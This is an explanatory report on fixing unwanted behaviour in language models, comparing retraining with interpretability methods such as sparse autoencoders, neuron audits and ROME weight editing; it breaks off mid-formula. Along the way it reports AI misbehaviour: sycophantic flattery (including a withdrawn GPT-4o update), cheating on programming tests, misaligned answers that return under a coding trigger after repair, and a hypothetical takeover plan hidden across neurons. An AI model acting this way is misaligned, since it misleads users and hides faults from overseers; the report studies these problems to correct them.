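# Correcting Unwanted Behaviour in Large Language Models by Changing Training Objectives or Inspecting Parameters

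## Two ways to correct a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers regularly find that a model does something nobody intended, such as inventing facts or cheating on a programming test. They can look inside the model for the cause and change what they find there, or they can train the model further to make the behaviour rarer, which they can do without knowing its cause.

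A chatbot might congratulate a user on her vision when she says she will leave her job and put her savings into an umbrella shop in a desert town. Researchers call this sycophancy, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) defines as the tendency of a language model to flatter users and affirm their beliefs. It also happens in commercial products. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes a sycophantic update to GPT-4o that it withdrew within days.

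### Parameters, activations and training

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units called neurons, by loose analogy with the brain. Each neuron combines numbers from the layer before and passes on the result. Every connection between neurons has a strength, called a parameter, or weight. Training sets the parameters, which then stay the same for every user and every question. An activation is a number that the model computes while processing a particular input. The umbrella question and a request for a soup recipe produce different activations, but the model uses the same parameters for both.

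In most of the network, activations and parameters are related by a matrix multiplication, y = Wx, where x is the list of activations coming into a layer, W is a grid of parameters and y is the list of activations going out. For example, in a layer with two inputs and one output, if the weights are 0.5 and −2 and the incoming activations are 4 and 1, the output is 0.5 × 4 + (−2) × 1 = 0. Between the multiplications, the network applies simple nonlinear functions, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without them, all the layers would reduce to a single multiplication. A new input changes x and y but not W. Changing one weight, however, alters the output for every input with a nonzero activation at that position, whatever the input is about. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes activations as representing information, and weights as reading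 it, transforming it and writing new information for later layers.

Training sets a language model's parameters automatically. It starts with roughly random values and adjusts them in small steps to raise or lower a chosen quantity, called the training objective. The objective changes from one stage of training to the next.

The longest stage is pretraining, in which the model predicts each next word in enormous amounts of text. Each error leads to small adjustments that make the right word more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Its training text included a great deal of both flattery and blunt criticism.

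Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are prompts with good responses, and the model learns to imitate the responses. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023) that for ChatGPT, pairs of paid people held many thousands of conversations in which one asked questions and the other impersonated a machine that answered politely and helpfully. Developers now also use responses written by existing models.

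Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own scored responses instead of on example answers. In OpenAI's description of its procedure, the model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The rule or model that scores the responses is called the reward function. Its scores may come from human judgements of the answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. A related family of methods trains directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. If the people who compare the answers like compliments, they may well prefer congratulations on the umbrella shop to a warning about the rainfall.

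### A fault that nobody wrote

An ordinary program that praised bad ideas would contain an instruction to do so. Josh Batson, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said in a conversation for Lawfare that an engineer wrote every line of such a program, and anyone who wants to know why it did something can step through the lines and see which one ran. A programmer can then delete the line that selects the compliment, and can usually tell from the surrounding code what else the deletion will affect.

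A language model has code too, but the code is a fairly short program for multiplying matrices, and it can be identical in a sycophantic model and a blunt one. The two models then differ only in their parameter values, none of which a person chose. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei repeats a saying of Chris Olah, his co-founder at Anthropic, that such systems are grown more than they are built, because developers set the conditions but the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain. Emmanuel Ameisen, also of Anthropic, used nearly the same words in an O'Reilly podcast, and added that his team works somewhat like biologists, switching off parts of the model to see whether it stops doing what they think those parts do.

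Anyone who holds the parameters can log every multiplication that led to the compliment, but the log would contain billions of entries without any explanation. Russell told the senators that language models are black boxes "not because we cannot examine their internals" but because those internals are largely impossible to understand. The ChatGPT model he had in mind had 175 billion parameters.

Russell explained the argument to a general audience in a 2023 interview with CNN. He asked readers to picture a chain-link fence covering 500 square miles, with about a trillion links that can each be tuned. Developers tweak the links until the network is good at predicting the next word, using 20 or 30 trillion words of text. The resulting model behaves very badly, so developers add a phase of human feedback, which Russell described as saying "Good dog!" and "Bad dog!" Each "Bad dog!" causes more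 tweaks across the network, and the developers hope that the model will not repeat the behaviour. When the interviewer asked whether companies should have to be transparent about these tweaks, Russell replied that it would make no difference. Several companies had already published their parameters, but this does not help if nobody, including the company, understands the principles on which they operate.

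The dog metaphor leaves out how feedback changes the parameters. For each parameter, an algorithm calculates which small change would have made the high-scoring reply more likely or the low-scoring reply less likely, and applies it. This works without anyone knowing what any parameter is for, so feedback can change a model that nobody understands, but for the same reason the change comes without a guarantee. Russell did not claim one. In his Senate testimony, he said that human feedback had reduced the frequency of racist remarks and dangerous advice, "although not to zero." He was describing the models and the science of 2023. Researchers have since found new ways to take parameters apart, and the following sections examine the evidence on both his pessimism about reading them and the power of the "Bad dog!" method.

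### Diagnosis and correction

Discussions of these methods often confuse diagnosis, which establishes what causes a behaviour, with correction, which makes the behaviour stop. Amodei separates them with a medical analogy in which a doctor uses an MRI scan to find a disease, prescribes a drug, and then scans again to see how the treatment is going. The scan does not cure the disease, and the drug can work even if the doctor has misunderstood the disease. Similarly, extra training on candid replies may stop the model from praising the umbrella shop, whatever caused the praise. OpenAI likewise did not need to know which parameters were at fault when it went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o.

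A diagnosis can also identify a stage of training instead of specific parameters. Yang and colleagues looked for the training stages where sycophancy originates in three open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3). These models have published checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved after each stage, and the researchers ran the same tests on every checkpoint. The first test counted how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back, and the second counted how often it sided with the user's stated opinions. The third, which is the closest to the umbrella shop example, scored replies to people seeking personal advice for empty validation and evasiveness.

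The checkpoints suggest that much of the sycophancy arises before training on human preferences, which earlier researchers had mostly blamed. On the advice test, OLMo 3 scored 52.9% after pretraining, 83.9% after supervised fine-tuning and 87.9% after preference training, so most of the rise came before preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the pushback test, however, all three models were most sycophantic straight after pretraining. The models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models that had themselves gone through preference training wrote a sizable portion of the fine-tuning examples, so human preferences may have influenced fine-tuning too.

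A developer can still use this diagnosis to decide which examples to replace before the next training run, but not to work out what to change in an existing model without retraining it.

Even if someone traced the compliments to particular parameters, they would still have to work out how to correct the behaviour. Changing those parameters might stop the compliments, but it might also damage the model's ordinary politeness or something else entirely, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

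### Reading parameters and reading activations

"Looking inside the model" can mean examining its weights or its activations. In the O'Reilly podcast, Ameisen speaks of looking "inside its weights" to find that a model is not doing the calculation it writes out. But throughout the conversation he describes activations, which show how neurons respond as a model processes text. For example, the same neurons become active for "tall" in English and for its French equivalent. Most people in the field would know what he meant, but someone who wants to repair a model needs to know which of the two a method has examined.

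In the second half of their study, Yang and colleagues used 450 prompts in which a user stated an opinion. For each prompt, they recorded the activations at one layer when the answer agreed with the user and again when it disagreed. The average difference between the two gave a direction in activation space associated with agreement. Adding this direction to SmolLM3's activations while it was writing raised its sycophancy rating from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100 on 20 prompts built around plausible but misguided beliefs. Subtracting it lowered the rating to 16.8, a small drop relative to its margin of error. This method doesn't change the model's parameters, so the effect lasts only while the intervention continues.

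The direction also does not reveal which weights produced it. Cao and colleagues note more generally that identifying a feature, a pattern of activations that stands for one concept, does not directly show which weights create or use it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) think this is why researchers have learned a lot about the representations that networks compute but little about how parameters do the computing. The usual methods fit a simpler substitute to the activations. The substitute has a different mathematical form from the network, which makes it a poor guide to which parameters to edit, and it also poorly predicts what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs. Their own method splits the parameters into small parts, and they used it to edit by hand a model with 67 million parameters, about 2,600 times fewer than the ChatGPT model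 mentioned in Russell's testimony.

However, although a model's parameters contain everything it could do, they do not by themselves show which parts of that it ever uses. Cao and colleagues note that a weight matrix can usually be split up in many ways, so they use activations to pick the split that corresponds to what the model actually does. But activations exist only for inputs that somebody has tried. If the chatbot flatters only users who mention their children, and nobody has tested it with such a user, the recorded activations may show no sign of the flattery.

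### What counts as a successful correction

A correction must stop the model from praising not only the umbrella shop but also bad ideas that no tester thought of. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten faults, including sycophancy, then checked whether the methods generalised, using a benchmark the agents never saw and simulated conversations of several turns. Methods that the agents had tuned on a single benchmark did not generalise. A correction must also preserve the model's other abilities, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered scores in general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) adds that the behaviour should not return when developers later train the model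 on something else. The hardest condition to verify is that the correction removes the fault instead of hiding it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure computer code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless replies. The harmful answers all but disappeared on the standard test. When the researchers preceded the same questions with a coding instruction like those in the original training data, harmful answers were ten times as common, though they still occurred in only 0.41% of cases.

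## Why size and structure make parameters hard to read

The fence in Russell's comparison has about a trillion links. A person inspecting one every second, day and night, would need about 31,700 years to get through them, but a computer can do it easily. The training algorithm already visits every parameter each time it makes an adjustment, and the hard part is working out what the parameters do.

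Researchers can also study parameters in groups, by treating each neuron as a unit along with the incoming weights that determine what it responds to and the outgoing weights that determine what it passes on. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, has about 1.5 billion parameters, but Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) gives its number of neurons as 307,200. Looking at one item a second without stopping, a person would need 47 years to get through the parameters but three and a half days to get through the neurons. Understanding a neuron takes longer than a second. If it took an hour, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 150 years. A thousand AI agents working around the clock would need 13 days, and companies that train models on tens of thousands of chips can afford to run that many.

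### Parts that work in combination

Testing n components one at a time takes n runs, which is feasible even when n is large. The website *Neuron Persona Library* documents such a test on a model with 442,368 neurons. Its creators pushed each neuron's activation up and then down, and each time asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or just under 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI.

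But testing components one at a time can miss effects that depend on two of them together. Suppose that either of two neurons is enough to make the chatbot praise the umbrella shop. If a researcher switches off one, the other still produces the compliment, so testing them separately suggests that neither matters. Something similar happens with factual knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

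A set of n components contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a million neurons form about 5 × 10^11 pairs. At a thousand tests a second, testing every pair would take about 16 years, and testing every group of three would take more than five million years. Each test would also cover only one prompt.

In practice, nobody tests every pair. Most pairs probably barely interact, and the calculation that training uses to adjust parameters can also estimate the effect of every component at once. These shortcuts often work, but they can miss combinations like the two neurons above, so computer scientists have asked whether any fast method could be guaranteed to find the right components.

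The components that together produce a behaviour are called a circuit, and the search for them is called circuit discovery. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, proves that many versions of this search are intractable in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain stacks of neurons that also make up a large part of every language model. A problem is intractable if, under standard assumptions, the time needed by any method that always finds the answer grows extremely fast with the size of the problem. Many versions remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough. The paper also identifies more modest questions about circuits that a computer can answer efficiently.

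*Hard to Explain* (2024), a related paper on explaining a network's decisions, shows where this kind of difficulty comes from. A computer can efficiently convert any logic circuit, made of "and", "or" and "not" operations, into an MLP. Questions about MLPs are therefore at least as hard as the same questions about logic circuits. One such question is whether any input makes a circuit's output true. A circuit with 300 yes-or-no inputs has 2^300 possible combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and no known method always avoids a search on this scale. Whether any prompt would make a chatbot praise a hopeless business plan is a question of the same form.

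These are worst-case results. They apply to the hardest networks of a given size, which may differ greatly from the networks that training produces. Training is also intractable in the worst case. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete* (1992) that this is true of finding parameters that fit the data perfectly, even for a network of three neurons. Developers still train networks with billions of parameters because they don't need a guarantee of the best result. Worst-case hardness likewise rules out a circuit-finding method that is both fast and always right, but not one that usually works. It also doesn't favour retraining over inspection, because a developer who retrains a model and wants to be certain that no prompt brings the compliments back faces the same search over prompts.

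A search can also find too many answers. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained tiny networks to compute simple logical functions of two inputs, then looked for every circuit that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Even these networks had so many candidate circuits that the search had to skip those using 70% or more of the network. Different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. The number of possible interpretations grows exponentially with the circuit's size. Two researchers could therefore explain the same compliment in different ways, both consistent with the tests, and recommend different repairs.

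### More concepts than neurons

Treating neurons as units is less helpful because a single neuron can stand for several things. In an early image model, researchers found a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* uses this example to introduce polysemantic neurons.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observed property of neurons, while superposition is one possible reason for it.

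Astral Codex Ten illustrates superposition with two neurons that represent five concepts. In one version of this example, each concept is an arrow of length 1, and the five arrows are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. Neuron A's activation gives the horizontal position of the arrow's tip, and neuron B's gives the vertical position. "Dog" is (1, 0), "apple" is (0.31, 0.95) and "heart" is (−0.81, 0.59). "Bread" and "chair" take the remaining two positions.

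To check for a concept, the next layer multiplies the activations by the concept's coordinates and adds the results. It ignores any total below 0.5. If the text is about a dog, the total is 1 for "dog", 0.31 for each of its two neighbours on the circle and negative for the others, so the layer detects only "dog". The two neurons together distinguish all five concepts, but someone who looked at neuron B alone would see it respond strongly to both apples and hearts, and would call it polysemantic.

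The arrangement fails when two concepts occur together. "Dog" plus "heart" gives activations of (0.19, 0.59). The totals are 0.19 for "dog", 0.19 for "heart" and 0.62 for "apple", so the next layer detects an apple that is not there. If each concept appears independently in one text in a thousand, this particular error occurs about once in a million texts. Training might well still favour the arrangement, because it lets the network represent three extra concepts. Larger networks have far more room for such arrangements, because thousands of neurons allow a huge number of directions that barely interfere with each other.

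### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, the directions are more informative than the neurons. Researchers look for these directions by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It takes a list of activations x and computes a much longer list of feature values, f = ReLU(Ax + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then uses the features to approximate the original activations, as x′ = Cf + d. Training adjusts A, b, C and d to minimise |x − x′|² + λ × (the sum of the values in f). The first term penalises errors in the approximation. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. For the two neurons above, a successful autoencoder would have five features, each active for one concept. People or other AI models then label each feature based on the texts that activate it.

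*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. In 2024, Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which reported the results, started from the superposition hypothesis and the idea that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, but the set was far from complete. Claude could list all the London boroughs, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

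An autoencoder can therefore miss concepts that the model plainly uses. The model may have a concept of insincere praise even if the autoencoder has no feature for it. According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), Olah has said that much of what is in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter."

The features that autoencoders find also have problems. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes early optimism fading in 2024 and 2025. Different teams mapped the same model and got different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also activate on vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. For practical jobs such as lie detection, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods. Claflin's *Feature Integration Spaces* adds that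 autoencoders consistently fail to eliminate polysemanticity, even when they rebuild activations accurately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists further faults, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers repeat the training with a different random start.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, produce plausible explanations even of networks whose parameters are still random. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while it lay in an MRI scanner. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict social emotions, because it had not corrected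 for the number of comparisons.

An autoencoder can find features with sensible labels even in a random network, possibly because the network scrambles its input text but preserves enough of the text's structure for the autoencoder to recover. A feature that activates on religious text could therefore reflect the text rather than anything the model learned. Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but a feature with a sensible label is weak evidence about how a model works unless researchers have run the same procedure on a random network for comparison.

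### Tracing a single reply

Even a perfect list of features would not explain how a model gets from a prompt to a reply. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tried to show the steps with attribution graphs. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder to replace the model's MLP layers with more readable features. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next word. They then removed the weak connections and grouped the remaining features by hand.

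Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their graph of the model's computation led from "Dallas" to a group of features for Texas, and from there to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model had used Texas as an intermediate step.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues wrote in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts themselves, so the rate for ordinary conversations could be quite different. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), said that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits even for prompts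 of tens of words.

Yang and colleagues used 450 opinion prompts to study sycophancy. At three hours per prompt, one person would need about 34 working weeks to analyse them all and, at the same success rate, would find satisfying explanations for about 110. AI agents could now do some of this work, so the time required is a weaker objection than it was in 2025.

The graphs also have gaps that more labour would not fix. They take the model's attention as given. Attention is the mechanism that moves information from one word's position to another's. If the chatbot praises the umbrella shop because it draws on the user's excitement and hardly at all on the word "desert", the graph can show how the model used the excitement, but not why it made so little use of "desert".

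### The claim that neurons are already clean

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too early. He had helped persuade it to do so by co-writing the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous and by starting the OpenAI project that in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He now attributes most apparent polysemanticity to badly designed early networks, weak tools and researchers who did not look hard enough for what a neuron's triggers had in common.

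Cammarata's best-known example is the cat-and-car neuron. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026), he now thinks it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. The corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also activate it, while round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata later revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

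He gives a different explanation for language models, which he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron acquires new meanings that develop from its earlier ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic.

Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, produced the figure that attracted most attention. Since an activation can be positive or negative, the audits treated each neuron as having two poles. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that the numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, a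 neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him.

The two studies used different models, tools and definitions, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure progress on a single scale, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter, thezvi. Cammarata makes a fairer comparison by returning to GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 2023 figure. In a random sample of 500 of its neurons, he now finds that about 70% have one main meaning. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the rise, but a looser definition could explain some of it. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) also reports his view that the work is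 "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability."

The number of meanings a neuron has depends on how a meaning is defined. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that splits a neuron's behaviour into separate meanings, such as one for causation and one for the use of prepositions. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a version of the system found about five meanings per neuron. Cammarata might call some of these offshoots of a single function, and neither count is wrong if it follows its own definition. A description is useful for repairing a model if it predicts what the neuron will do.

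### Testing descriptions of neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, tests this on the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and another model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage of text. These predictions were right 95% of the time when the task was to tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text. This is a fairly easy test, because a rough idea of the topic is enough to tell, for example, a passage about Colorado from a random one.

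In a harder test, the model predicted a neuron's activation word by word. The researchers switched the neuron off, which damaged the main model's predictions, and then put the predicted activations in its place. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage they judged repairable. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The merely plausible kind of description that Méloux and colleagues warn about would be unlikely to pass these tests. But Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

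They also found that most of the model's neurons have little effect on how it processes any given token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9%. If this is typical, researchers can ignore most neurons when they study a particular reply.

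### Do larger models become easier to read?

Cammarata thinks larger models can be easier to read. He trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. In a small version, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "bigger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognize in the first place", and that each explained neuron narrows down what its neighbours could be doing. His figures of 70% for GPT-2 XL and 90% for Qwen3-32B fit this idea, but the two models also differ in design and training, so size may not be the reason.

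*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, reaches a more mixed conclusion. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than the 2.9% in Goodfire's paper. In all four families of models without experts, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

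| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed for one token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total grew 36-fold. The number of possible pairs among these neurons grew even faster, from about 98 million to about 41 billion. Each neuron in a larger model may well be easier to describe, as Cammarata argues, but an explanation of any one token has to cover many more neurons.

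The reply also found that Goodfire's figure depends on which neurons are counted. Goodfire had left alone a shared group of neurons that processes every token. With this group included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss. Both shares are still small. The study did not test whether neurons have one main job, but inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test that.

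### From naming neurons to explaining behaviour

Most descriptions of neurons cover what makes them fire, but a repair also depends on how they affect the output, which can be quite different. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B whose triggers look like a strange mixture but whose effect is simple. It pushes the model towards the word "John", both in questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

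Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They also found that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to that fact. These findings support Cammarata's view that neurons are readable and weaken the older argument that knowledge spread over many neurons must be unreadable. However, a researcher still has to work out how all those neurons produce the answer together.

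Nanda's main worry is about combinations of this kind. In the Hindustan Times article, he imagines a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Researchers could label both neurons accurately and still miss the plan. Sycophancy raises a milder version of the same problem. A model might have readable neurons for business plans, enthusiasm and encouragement, all of which it also needs for honest advice, so the fault would be in how it combines them. Cammarata expects "deception" to break down into smaller parts that researchers will have to discover by looking. He suggests mapping the whole network first, which might be most of what interpretability needs, though he calls that idea highly speculative.

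Such a map would also have to cover more than neurons. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects researchers to need different tools for attention and for the running store of information passed between layers, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Goodfire and its critics examined only open language models, and testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques apply to closed models with unpublished designs.

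Rare faults also complicate the finding that models barely need their weak activations, because the 2.9% rise in loss is an average over a large amount of text. The harmful answers that remained in *Conditional misalignment* were rare even with the coding instruction that brought them out. If a behaviour that rare depended entirely on weak activations, removing them could change it completely but barely affect the average loss. Anyone using the simplified model to explain a fault would first have to check that it still had the fault.

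## Experiments that edit parameters to change behaviour

Facts are convenient for testing parameter edits because anyone can check whether the model's answer has changed. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced the best-known editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They used it to make models behave as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. ROME finds where a model stores a fact and then rewrites the weights there. If the same two steps worked for sycophancy, a developer could find the weights that produce the praise for the umbrella shop and change only those.

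### Locating a fact and rewriting it

Meng and colleagues located facts by causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it continues with "Seattle", and recorded its activations. They then added random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" and ran the prompt again, which made "Seattle" improbable. They repeated the noisy run many times, restoring the recorded activations at a different token and layer each time. If a single restoration made "Seattle" probable again, the activations restored there carried information about the fact. Over about a thousand facts, restoring the MLP activations in the middle layers had an especially large effect at the last token of the subject's name.

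The edit changes one weight matrix in one of these MLPs. The matrix W takes a list of neuron activations, k, and produces v = Wk, which the layer adds to the running store of information that later layers read. Meng and colleagues treat this as a lookup table, in which k is the key and v is the value. For the Eiffel Tower, the key k\* is the average of the neuron activations at the end of the tower's name in various sentences. The new value v\* is an output that would make the model answer "Rome". A search finds it with the same kind of calculation that training uses, but adjusts v\* instead of the weights. The new matrix is then

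W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The bracket (v\* − Wk\*) is the gap between the wanted output and the current one. C is a grid that records how strongly neurons fire together in ordinary text, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and a column multiplied by a row gives a grid of the same shape as W. When the input is k\*, the fraction cancels and the output is exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes in proportion to k\*ᵀC⁻¹k, which measures the overlap between k and k\*. Using C keeps the total disturbance to ordinary text as small as possible.

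An example is the layer with weights 0.5 and −2 from the beginning of this report, with C left out for simplicity. The input (4, 1) gave an output of 0. To make the output 17, the formula adds 17 × (4, 1)/17, or (4, 1), to the weights, which become 4.5 and −1. The input (1, −4), which has no overlap with (4, 1), gives 8.5 both before and after. But the output for (4, 0), which the edit was not meant to change, goes from 2 to 18.

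A change of this form is called rank-one because a single column and a single row describe all of it. In GPT-2 XL, it changes about 10 million entries of W but can be specified with only 8,000 numbers. When Meng and colleagues inserted false facts, the false answer became more probable than the true one almost every time, and in about 96% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit was not meant to affect, the model preferred the correct answer about 75% of the time, down only slightly from about 78% before the edit.

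*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues, found that the success of an edit was almost unrelated to the tracing result for that fact and layer, even though ROME's success had seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right place. The researchers edited facts at different layers of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, but much the same layers worked well whatever tracing had found for a particular fact. Once a statistical model included the layer, adding the tracing results barely improved its predictions of edit success. Even in the most favourable of several variants of the editing task, the tracing results explained only a few percent more of the variance.

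One plausible reason is that an edit can work without removing the stored fact. Later layers receive the sum of earlier layers' outputs, so an edit in any of many layers can outweigh "Paris" if it pushes strongly enough towards "Rome". Tracing can therefore correctly identify where activations carry a fact and still be a poor guide to which weights to change. Someone who correctly traced the umbrella compliments to the twelfth layer would still have to try edits in several layers and judge them by the replies. Hase and colleagues tested one family of tracing methods on one kind of behaviour, so their result doesn't rule out a better way to choose which weights to edit.

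### Detecting an error without correcting it

*Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026) found a similar gap in a medical task, but with interventions on activations. The researchers used 400 short patient descriptions, of which physicians had judged 144 hazardous and 256 benign. They trained a probe, a small classifier, on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Given a random hazardous case and a random benign one, the probe scored the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time, but the model's own answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazardous cases.

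The researchers then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing activations while a model was running. In Steerling-8B, a model built around human-readable concepts, adjusting the relevant concepts corrected 20% of the missed hazards but lost 53% of the correct detections, which was no better than making random changes. In Qwen, 3,695 sparse-autoencoder features differed significantly between the groups compared, but changing them had no effect on the answers. The most successful intervention pushed Qwen's activations strongly along a direction associated with truthfulness. It corrected 24% of the misses and lost 6% of the correct detections, which would raise the number of hazards flagged from about 65 to about 80.

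The probe's score shows that the activations contained enough information to separate the cases, but not that the model used this information to write its answer. Changing a signal that the answer does not depend on will achieve little. As its authors acknowledge, the study covered only two models and no methods that change training. The second limit matters here because the labelled cases that trained the probe could also have been used for fine-tuning, and the experiment did not test how many of the missed hazards that would have corrected.

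### Subtracting one fine-tuning from another

Contrastive weight steering edits parameters without locating anything. Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger presented it in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (ICLR 2026). To use it on the umbrella problem, a developer would fine-tune one copy of the model on flattering replies and another copy on candid replies. If θ is the full list of the original parameters, and θ₊ and θ₋ are the lists for the flattering and candid copies, the corrected model is

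θ′ = θ − s(θ₊ − θ₋)

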